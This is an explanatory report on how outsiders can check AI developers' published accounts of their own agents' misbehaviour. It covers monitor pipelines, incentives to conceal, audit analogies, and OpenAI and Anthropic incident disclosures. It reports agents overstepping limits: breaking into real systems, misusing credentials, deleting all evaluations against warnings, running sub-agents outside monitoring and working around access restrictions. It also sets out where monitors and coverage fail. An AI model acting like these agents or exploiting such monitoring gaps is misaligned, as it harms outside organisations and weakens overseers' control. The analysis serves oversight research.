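# Independent verification of AI developers' reports on their own agents' misbehaviour

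## How internal monitoring works and what a developer's report claims

Independent verification of AI developers' misbehaviour reports means that people outside an AI company check what the company publishes about the conduct of its own agents. Agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code terminal or a browser. An engineer might ask an agent to find out why a program crashes, and the agent will open files, run commands, read the error messages and try out repairs, possibly for hours and with nobody watching each step. Developers sell agents to customers and also use them inside the company, including models they have not released to the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists internal uses that include writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models.

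Misaligned behaviour is any action by an agent that its developer or user did not want and would not have approved. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 on rare occasions used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. In July 2026, models being tested inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues point out that agents in internal use may also have access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to the systems used to train the next model. Misaligned behaviour there can therefore do more damage than it would on a customer's laptop.

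Some developers look for misaligned behaviour in their own agents and publish what they find. The problem is that the same developer keeps the records, searches them, counts the cases and decides what to publish.

### From an agent's run to a published case

As an agent works, the company's systems store a transcript of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Transcripts can be very long. Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the transcripts alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with no human turns in between.

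People cannot read many records of that size, so a monitor, which is an AI model or program, goes through the transcripts first and flags suspicious ones for human review. Monitors do better when they can see the agent's chain of thought. The evaluation organisation METR built a prototype test of how well monitors catch agents that pursue a side task (*Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, access to the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. It is uncertain how long developers can count on this help. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile" opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and models do not always write down everything that bears on their actions.

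Monitoring is often offline, meaning the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes this arrangement at both Anthropic and OpenAI in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. The alternative is to intervene while the agent works. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced a program for its test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from its model tests, after the fact. Offline monitoring cannot prevent the harm it finds, but it leaves a stored record that anyone with access can search again.

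Most of what a monitor flags is harmless, because misbehaviour is rare and even a small error rate across a huge number of harmless runs produces more false alarms than there are real cases. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor that examined every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs in a test set and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When a filter first picked out the actions worth examining, the monitor caught 72.8%, false alarms fell to 5.9%, and the process used 69% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. About half of the 149 runs in that test were unsafe, a far higher share than in daily use. At a company with a million harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 5.9% would produce 59,000 flags for somebody to read.

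Nobody employs enough reviewers for that. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that, in practice, the number of cases people can review determines the monitor's alarm threshold. If the monitor gives its highest score to more harmless runs than the reviewers can handle, no threshold will work. Developers therefore also filter the flags. Anthropic reported that its monitor raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week in February 2026, and that after a second model had removed common false alarms, a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 transcripts. The company had tested the monitor but not the filter. A filter can discard a true case along with the false alarms, in which case no person learns of the misbehaviour the monitor caught.

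A person then reviews whatever remains after filtering and judges whether the behaviour is worrying. Reviewers make mistakes too, and Anthropic found that its own had dismissed some correct flags from automated monitors as false positives. Those flags concerned flawed training environments (the exercises on which a model learns) rather than agents at work, but the judgement is similar.

A reviewer who thinks a case is real escalates it to colleagues who can investigate and act. Anthropic wrote that it is more likely to staff an investigation into a major problem than into a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. It also wrote that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. The developer then decides which escalated cases to publish, how much detail to give and how to describe them. When GovAI surveyed the field, it knew of only two companies,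 Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring.

### What a reported count depends on

Each of these steps loses some cases, and the losses multiply:

reported cases = runs × true rate × coverage × sensitivity × chance of escalation × chance of disclosure

The true rate is the fraction of runs that contain misaligned behaviour. Coverage is the fraction of agent activity that a monitor examines. Sensitivity is the probability that the monitor flags misbehaviour in the activity it examines. The chance of escalation is the probability that a flagged case reaches investigation, which falls if a filter wrongly discards flags or a tired reviewer overlooks them. The chance of disclosure is the probability that the developer publishes an escalated case.

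The numbers in the following table are invented. Two developers each have 1,000,000 agent runs in a year, and one in 10,000 of each developer's runs contains misaligned behaviour, so each developer has 100 true cases.

| | Developer A: factor | Developer A: cases left | Developer B: factor | Developer B: cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | | 100 | | 100 |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 80 | 0.9 | 90 |
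| Sensitivity | 0.7 | 56 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Chance of escalation | 0.5 | 28 | 0.75 | 54 |
| Chance of disclosure | 0.5 | 14 | 1.0 | 54 |

Developer A reports 14 cases and Developer B reports 54, although their agents behave equally badly. A newspaper that ranked the two by their published counts would make Developer B look worse, and would punish it for monitoring more thoroughly and disclosing more. Even if Developer A's agents misbehaved three times as often, the company would report only 42 cases, still fewer than Developer B. For the same reason, a count that rises from one year to the next may mean that the agents got worse or that the monitor improved.

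A report of no cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that Developer A had 10 true cases instead of 100. If each has a 14% chance of being published, independently of the others, the chance that none is published is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%.

Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic, because health authorities only hear of patients who see a doctor, get the right diagnosis and have their case reported. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* calls this a surveillance pyramid and corrects for it by dividing, at each level, by the probability that a case reaches the next. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* does much the same, but uses ranges instead of single values because the probabilities are uncertain. For Developer A, the correction factor is 1 divided by 0.14, or about 7.1, and multiplying the 14 reported cases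 by it gives the original 100. The Toronto researchers estimated their probabilities from three existing datasets, but an outsider looking at an AI company usually has only what the company provides, and cannot calculate the true rate from the reported count without those probabilities.

Even a published coverage figure can mislead, because it measures the share of activity that is monitored, while the number of cases missed depends on where the misbehaviour occurs. If 60 of Developer A's 100 true cases fell in the unmonitored fifth of its activity, coverage would still be 0.8, but the company would report 7 cases instead of 14. Something like this has happened. OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was outside its monitoring, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, as Charnock and colleagues note.

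Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many true cases the monitor missed. Anthropic and OpenAI estimate it using synthetic attacks, which are transcripts their staff construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. They then count how many the monitor flags. The estimate is reliable only if the constructed attacks resemble real ones. GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of output they monitor for each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the fraction that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. With those figures an outsider could fill in most of the formula, but not the chance of disclosure, because synthetic transcripts can't test what managers would do with a real and possibly embarrassing case.

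### Four things to check

An outsider assessing a self-report can ask whether the records are complete, whether they are authentic, whether someone searched them well, and whether the published description is fair. The outsider might be a legislator, a journalist or an auditor of the kind that Brundage and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2026. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to another. The kinds of evidence in the following sections, from a developer's own figures to reports compelled by law, differ in which of the four questions they can help answer.

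Records are complete when every run within the stated scope has left a full transcript and the people searching have all the transcripts. Anthropic's account of its security incidents shows that records can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had picked out, and found the same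 four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search is far better evidence than the first scan, but Anthropic again decided which transcripts to include.

Authenticity means that a transcript matches what the agent did. Charnock and colleagues recount that in the Hugging Face case, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research found that some activity was missing from the transcripts and that some transcripts did not match the agents' actions. A monitor that reads a false transcript perfectly will still reach a false conclusion, so testing the monitor alone cannot show whether its conclusions are true.

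How well a developer searches its records depends on coverage, sensitivity, filters and reviewers together, and outside testing of Anthropic's monitors has found gaps. Of the four questions, repetition helps most with whether the developer searched well. If the records are complete and authentic, a second team can search a sample with its own methods and compare its findings with the developer's.

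A fair description is one that the records support, in both its count and its explanation of the incidents. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, and either number is defensible if the report makes clear what it is counting. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. It based that explanation on the models' chains of thought. Anthropic later reran the models from points within the transcripts, altering the evidence in front of them, and examined their internal activity. It concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards the simulation explanation despite considerable evidence against it, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A reader with only the July text could not have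 known that the explanation was too favourable.

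## The conflict of interest: theory and evidence from other audited industries

Publishing a case of misbehaviour by its own agents can hurt a developer in several ways. Customers may lose trust in the product, and investors in the company. Legislators and regulators may ask questions, as Rep. Casar's office did in a public list after Anthropic disclosed its first three security incidents. Anyone the agent harmed can use the published account in a lawsuit. If the case points to a fault in the model, managers may have to delay a release while competitors go ahead with theirs. In return, the developer can correct the fault before it does more damage, and its willingness to admit bad news gives people some reason to believe its good news.

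Concealment costs nothing unless the case comes out. If it does, the developer has to answer for the cover-up as well as the case. Let R be the cost of reporting, after subtracting whatever the developer gains by it, C the cost of exposure after concealment, and p the chance of exposure. A developer that looks only to its own costs will report when

R < p × C

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million and exposure after concealment costs it $100 million (both figures are invented). With a 10% chance of exposure, concealment costs $10 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. The break-even chance of exposure is 20/100, or 20%. At 30%, concealment costs $30 million on average, and reporting is cheaper.

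The chance of exposure varies widely between cases. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, the victim may notice and report it publicly. But probably nobody outside the company will hear about an internal agent that misuses an employee's login. If developers follow the condition even roughly, cases with outside witnesses will be overrepresented among those published.

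### The incentive not to look

The condition applies only to cases the developer knows about, and a developer can avoid the choice by not finding them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, cite Matthews and Postlewaite's 1985 argument that sellers may decline to collect data on their product's quality so that nobody can later demand to see it. An AI developer has a further reason not to look for cases, because a better monitor finds more of them, which makes its agents look worse.

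Suppose, in the earlier example, that a case the developer did not know about costs it $60 million if it comes out, instead of $100 million, because nobody can accuse it of a cover-up. Such a case is also less likely to come out, since no employee can leak it. For a known case, the developer picks the cheaper of reporting and concealing.

| | Chance of exposure, known but concealed case | Expected cost of a known case | Chance of exposure, unknown case | Expected cost of an unknown case | Extra cost of knowing |
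|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside scrutiny | 10% | $10m (conceal) | 5% | $3m | $7m |
| Strong protection for whistleblowers | 30% | $20m (report) | 5% | $3m | $17m |
| Outsiders search the transcripts | 30% | $20m (report) | 30% | $18m | $2m |

With little scrutiny, the developer profits from searching only if catching a fault early saves more than $7 million per case. Protecting whistleblowers gives the developer a reason to report what it knows, but it also gives it more reason to stay ignorant, because employees can reveal only what somebody inside has found. When outsiders search the transcripts, they can find cases that nobody inside knew about, so staying ignorant saves the developer very little. The dollar amounts depend on the invented figures, but the direction of the effect does not. A policy that punishes only concealment weakens the developer's motive to search unless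 somebody also checks how hard it searched.

### Why silence is not always bad news

Economists have argued that market pressure alone should lead firms to disclose what they know. This argument, usually called "unraveling", goes back to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives a short account. Suppose there are many firms whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and each firm knows its own quality and can prove it. If all of them stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so firms of quality 4 and 5 would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then assume that the silent firms had an average quality of 2, so firms of quality 3 would disclose. That would lower the average among silent firms to 1.5, and firms of quality 2 would disclose too. Only firms of quality 1 would have no reason to disclose, and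 buyers would infer their quality from their silence.

For this to work, firms must be able to prove what they disclose, disclosure must be cheap, and buyers must know that the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, the manager may know nothing, and buyers can't tell an ignorant manager from one who is hiding something.

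The more plausible it is that a firm doesn't know its own quality, the more it can hide. Suppose that half of the firms in the example don't know theirs. A silent firm may then be an ignorant one, of average quality 3, or an informed one with something to hide. If informed firms of quality 1 and 2 stay silent, buyers who reason correctly will estimate a silent firm's quality at about 2.6. That is above the true quality of both, so they stay silent, and only informed firms of quality 3 and above disclose. If just 10% of firms were ignorant, buyers would estimate a silent firm's quality at about 1.7, and informed firms of quality 2 would disclose too.

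AI developers fit Dye's model fairly well. Outsiders rarely know how much agent activity a company monitors or how often its monitor catches misbehaviour, so a silent developer may have found nothing, searched poorly, or found something and withheld it. If developers published both figures, ignorance would be a less believable excuse for silence, which would restore some of the pressure to disclose.

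People are poor at inferring bad news from a firm's silence, even when everyone knows that the firm is informed. Jin and colleagues had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s but withheld most of the 2s. Withholding a 2 was the most profitable choice, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Over 45 rounds, the players reached full disclosure only when they learned the true number after every round. Giving them general statistics late in the session on how often senders disclosed did not have that effect. Outsiders reading AI developers' reports are like the players who did not learn the true number, since they rarely find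 out afterwards what a developer withheld.

Readers should treat a developer's statement that "we found no serious cases" with much the same suspicion as silence. In the unravelling argument, a good firm can prove its quality, but a developer can't prove that it found nothing without showing how it searched. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer had a serious case last year. If the developer's monitoring would catch such a case 90% of the time, an honest report of none lowers the probability to about 9%. If the monitoring would catch it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence, depending on what the developer counts as "serious". If a developer with 90% detection classed half of the serious cases it caught as minor, a report of none should lower the probability only to about 35%.

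### The Gujarat audit trial

Hiring an outside checker does not remove the conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays the checker. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

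Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

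The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. They assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

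Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors in that system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings were suspiciously concentrated just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

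The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit did not change significantly. Plants far above the limit had the most to fear from an accurate audit because the regulator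 reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Because the reforms were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on each other, because back-checks do little while auditors need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and auditors can take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks it. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

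### Boeing's certification of its own aircraft

The US aviation regulator has let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines how this worked for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

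About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as authorised representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They judged whether designs met the rules, while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. Each representative had once dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but a later arrangement placed Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the agency's experts. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

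The committee's staff found four occasions on which representatives had left the FAA uninformed or had approved a misleading description:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement, and the FAA did not hear of the concern.
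- Several representatives knew that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, and no specific rule required them to.
- In 2017 a representative did not tell the FAA that a sensor warning was not working on most of the fleet, although the aircraft's certification required it.

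Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing disputed part of it, saying the 2013 meeting had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record limited the name to internal use. A separate technical review commissioned by the FAA also found that the oversight office had too few engineers, and it found signs of undue pressure on representatives.

The most useful detail for AI is that the system failed with little outright lying. Engineers found problems, colleagues explained them away, and nobody had a clear duty to tell the regulator. The employees who review a monitor's flags at an AI company are even less independent, because they act only for the developer. The Boeing case also shows a weakness in the simple condition for disclosure. With hindsight, candour about MCAS would have cost the company far less than the crashes did, but people deciding what to pass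 on may badly underestimate both the chance of a disaster and its cost.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers and their assessors have the same basic relationship as the plants and auditors in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Anthropic paid the consulting firm Accenture for its assessment work, and METR has said that it depends on good relations with developers. But the Gujarat reforms relied on conditions that are mostly absent in AI.

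Pollution audits have a settled measure. The engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's reading at the same outlet with the same equipment and compare both numbers with a legal limit. Misaligned behaviour has no unit or limit, and two competent people may read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong. A back-check on AI would be easier in one respect, because a second team can read exactly the same stored transcript, if it is authentic, whereas pollution changes between visits.

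Competent AI auditors are also scarce. Random assignment needs a pool of available auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the number of frontier AI auditors quickly without losing quality. An assessor also needs time to learn how a particular company stores its records and runs its agents. Financial auditors need similar time to learn about a new client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

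There are also very few frontier developers. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI assessor that loses one developer as a client may lose a large share of its income and access. The Gujarat trial also could not usefully be repeated with AI developers, because randomly dividing a handful of companies into two groups would reveal little.

Some of the reforms do not require a large market or an agreed unit. A central fund could pay assessors, and a second team could re-read a random sample of the transcripts that the first had judged harmless. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying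 auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. These reforms will change behaviour only if somebody acts on the findings. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants, so plant operators had reason to care what an honest auditor would write.

### Reasons to be candid

Developers have some reasons to be candid. Customers, insurers and investors want to know whether a company's safeguards work, so a developer's record of candour is valuable to them. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that, even in Gujarat's corrupt audit market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices. They note that reputation matters more where a few auditors dominate the market, but that recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight. Developers also need accurate internal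 information, because an agent that misuses credentials or damages files harms its own company first. This gives them a reason to search thoroughly for misbehaviour, but a weaker reason to publish what they find.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for candour among AI developers. It disclosed a fourth security incident after announcing three, and conceded that its first explanation of Claude's behaviour had been too confident. The concession is the stronger evidence, because outsiders without the transcripts and access to the model could hardly have shown that the explanation was wrong. A company that corrected itself only when it expected exposure would have left the explanation alone. However, the incidents involved other organisations' systems, so a victim might have come forward, and Anthropic's staff found the fourth while gathering material for METR.

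## What developers' own figures and disclosures show

Most of what outsiders know about agents used inside AI companies comes from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both published figures on their monitoring in early 2026. Later that year, both disclosed serious incidents from activity that those figures did not cover, which gives outsiders some basis for judging how informative the figures were.

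### OpenAI's figures for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company had run its system for five months and monitored tens of millions of agent runs. The monitor, OpenAI's own model GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined each run, including the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of its end and gave suspicious runs a category and a severity level.

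No real run triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (sustained pursuit of a hidden goal). About 1,000 runs triggered moderate-level alerts. Many of these came from employees deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system, so the number of real alerts was smaller.

The problems OpenAI described mostly involved agents that tried too hard to finish a task. One agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop. The company said it had seen no evidence of agents with aims beyond the assigned task.

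How strong the evidence is from finding zero cases in tens of millions of runs depends on the monitor's sensitivity. A monitor that would catch three cases on average will catch none about 5% of the time, so statisticians often treat three as the plausible upper limit when the count is zero. If the monitor catches 90% of the most serious cases, about 3 could therefore have occurred without it finding any. If it catches 50%, about 6 could have occurred, and if it catches 10%, about 30. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in real use. The monitor had a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company noted that this test was in several respects easier than real use.

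Less than 0.1% of the coding agents' traffic was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. If OpenAI had 20 million runs and measured traffic in runs, up to 20,000 runs would still have been unmonitored. The figure applied only to coding agents in internal use, not to tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its figures in several places, including the system card released with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. Some of these describe individual cases in detail. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of such cases, describes how a user asked an agent to end one evaluation and the agent took down all evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

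The February 2026 risk report, which gave the figure of about 10,000 flags a week, lists other ways Anthropic watches its agents. Employees may notice odd behaviour during ordinary work, and the company monitors proposed changes to its code as well as general security. An April update included evaluations of the offline monitor and a section on monitoring during training and testing.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The article gives more weight to Anthropic's admission that it did not run its biological weapons filters on conversations with its contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April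 2026. The lapse is little evidence about agents' own misbehaviour, because those filters guard against misuse by people. But it shows that a safeguard can be missing from part of a company's activity for a long time, and the filters were still off when the February report came out.

The August report also describes an agent at Anthropic that started several sub-agents, which are further agents that take on parts of a task. These ran outside the company's monitoring, and staff learned of them because one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company would probably not have known if the sub-agent had done something less noticeable. At the time of the report, offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all work on sensitive computing clusters. On 31 August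 Anthropic wrote that it had extended the monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

### Why outsiders cannot calculate overall effectiveness

In its study of offline monitoring, GovAI concluded that outsiders could not assess how well either company's system worked as a whole. It found that Anthropic reported how often its monitor flagged synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person.

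That omission can make a large difference. Suppose a company runs 200 synthetic attacks. Its monitor flags 180, a second filter passes 120 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90. The company could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90%, although its staff would have investigated only 45% of the attacks. If the monitoring covers 80% of agent activity, staff would investigate only 36% of all such attacks.

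Outsiders could do this calculation for a real company if it published the four figures GovAI asks for. GovAI also recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks similar to real ones.

The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of tests shows why GovAI wants a separate coverage figure for each type of deployment. The delay between an attack and its detection also needs a careful definition, because OpenAI's figure of 30 minutes is the time until the monitor has examined a run, and a person may learn of the problem later.

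In September, Anthropic provided a little evidence on whether synthetic attacks resemble real ones. It ran its new offline monitors on the transcripts of three real security incidents, and they caught two but would have missed the one that worried the company most. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but real incidents are a better test than constructed ones, and a developer that has had some could routinely publish how its current monitors perform on them.

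### The overlap with employees' reports

OpenAI offered one piece of evidence on its monitor's sensitivity that did not depend on synthetic attacks. The monitor had independently flagged every case of agent behaviour that employees reported through internal channels, as well as others that people might have overlooked. On this evidence, it appears to miss very little.

The reasoning resembles a method called capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what share of it carries marks. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same method works for two searches for misbehaviour:

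estimated total = (cases found by the monitor × cases reported by employees) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose a monitor finds 90 cases and employees report 20, 18 of which the monitor also found. The estimated total is 90 × 20 ÷ 18, or 100. The monitor and the employees together found 92 different cases, so both missed about 8. The monitor's estimated sensitivity is 18 out of 20, or 90%. If the monitor had found every case the employees reported, as OpenAI's monitor did, the estimated total would be 90 and the estimated sensitivity 100%.

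This works only if the cases that employees notice are as hard for the monitor to catch as all the others. With fish, it fails when some are easy to catch and others hide at the bottom, because both batches are then mostly the easy ones. Misbehaviour probably poses the same problem. An employee will notice an agent that deletes the wrong files, and so will almost any monitor, but both may overlook a small, plausible-looking change to code. The invented numbers below show how far off the estimate can be.

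| | Real cases | Found by the monitor | Reported by employees | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Subtle cases | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 190 | 20 | 20 |

In this example, the monitor found all 20 cases that employees reported and 170 others, so its developer could make the same two statements that OpenAI made. The formula gives an estimate of 190 × 20 ÷ 20, or 190 total cases, and a sensitivity of 100%, but the real total is 1,000 and the real sensitivity is 19%. Even if employees had also reported 10 of the 900 subtle cases, and the monitor had found one of those 10, the formula would give a total of only about 271.

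GovAI makes the same objection, that the overlap is uninformative if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. The number of employee reports also matters. If there were only 10, a monitor with a sensitivity of 74% would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all, even if employees noticed subtle and obvious cases equally often.

A better comparison would use a second search that fails in different ways from the first. For instance, people could read a random sample of transcripts in full, because random selection does not favour obvious cases. But when misbehaviour is rare, the sample has to be very large. If one run in 10,000 contains misaligned behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts will most likely contain none.

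OpenAI's statement rules out the monitor missing things employees could see for themselves, but it gives no grounds for estimating how many subtle cases remain.

### What later searches found

The incidents that came to light from July onwards are a harder test of self-reports, because they show what companies did not know when they published earlier ones. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests, and it found three incidents within a day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model on a hacking exercise reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner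 had left the test environment connected to the internet.

In the incident whose impact Anthropic considered most serious, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the host site removed it. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic described its search as proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the search began only after a competitor had published an incident of its own.

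The three incidents comprised six runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but in many of them it may never have come near a real target, so this is not the rate at which it attacks real systems when it has the chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of AISI's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The two results don't contradict each other, but the one in 23,500 alone would give a misleading picture of how the model behaves when it can reach the internet.

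Anthropic's fourth incident, which its first search had missed, dated from January 2026. The wider scan that followed found all four again and no others as severe. This is also an overlap estimate, with similar weaknesses. A scan that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four known ones about 5% of the time. The four were also much alike, as all occurred in hacking exercises from the same testing partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it ran the scan. The scan is good evidence that few similar incidents remain in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

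Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes other kinds of incidents, in which agents exploited a flaw in software on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. They are therefore consistent with its September statement that it had found no others as severe, but that statement did not mean that its agents had otherwise behaved well.

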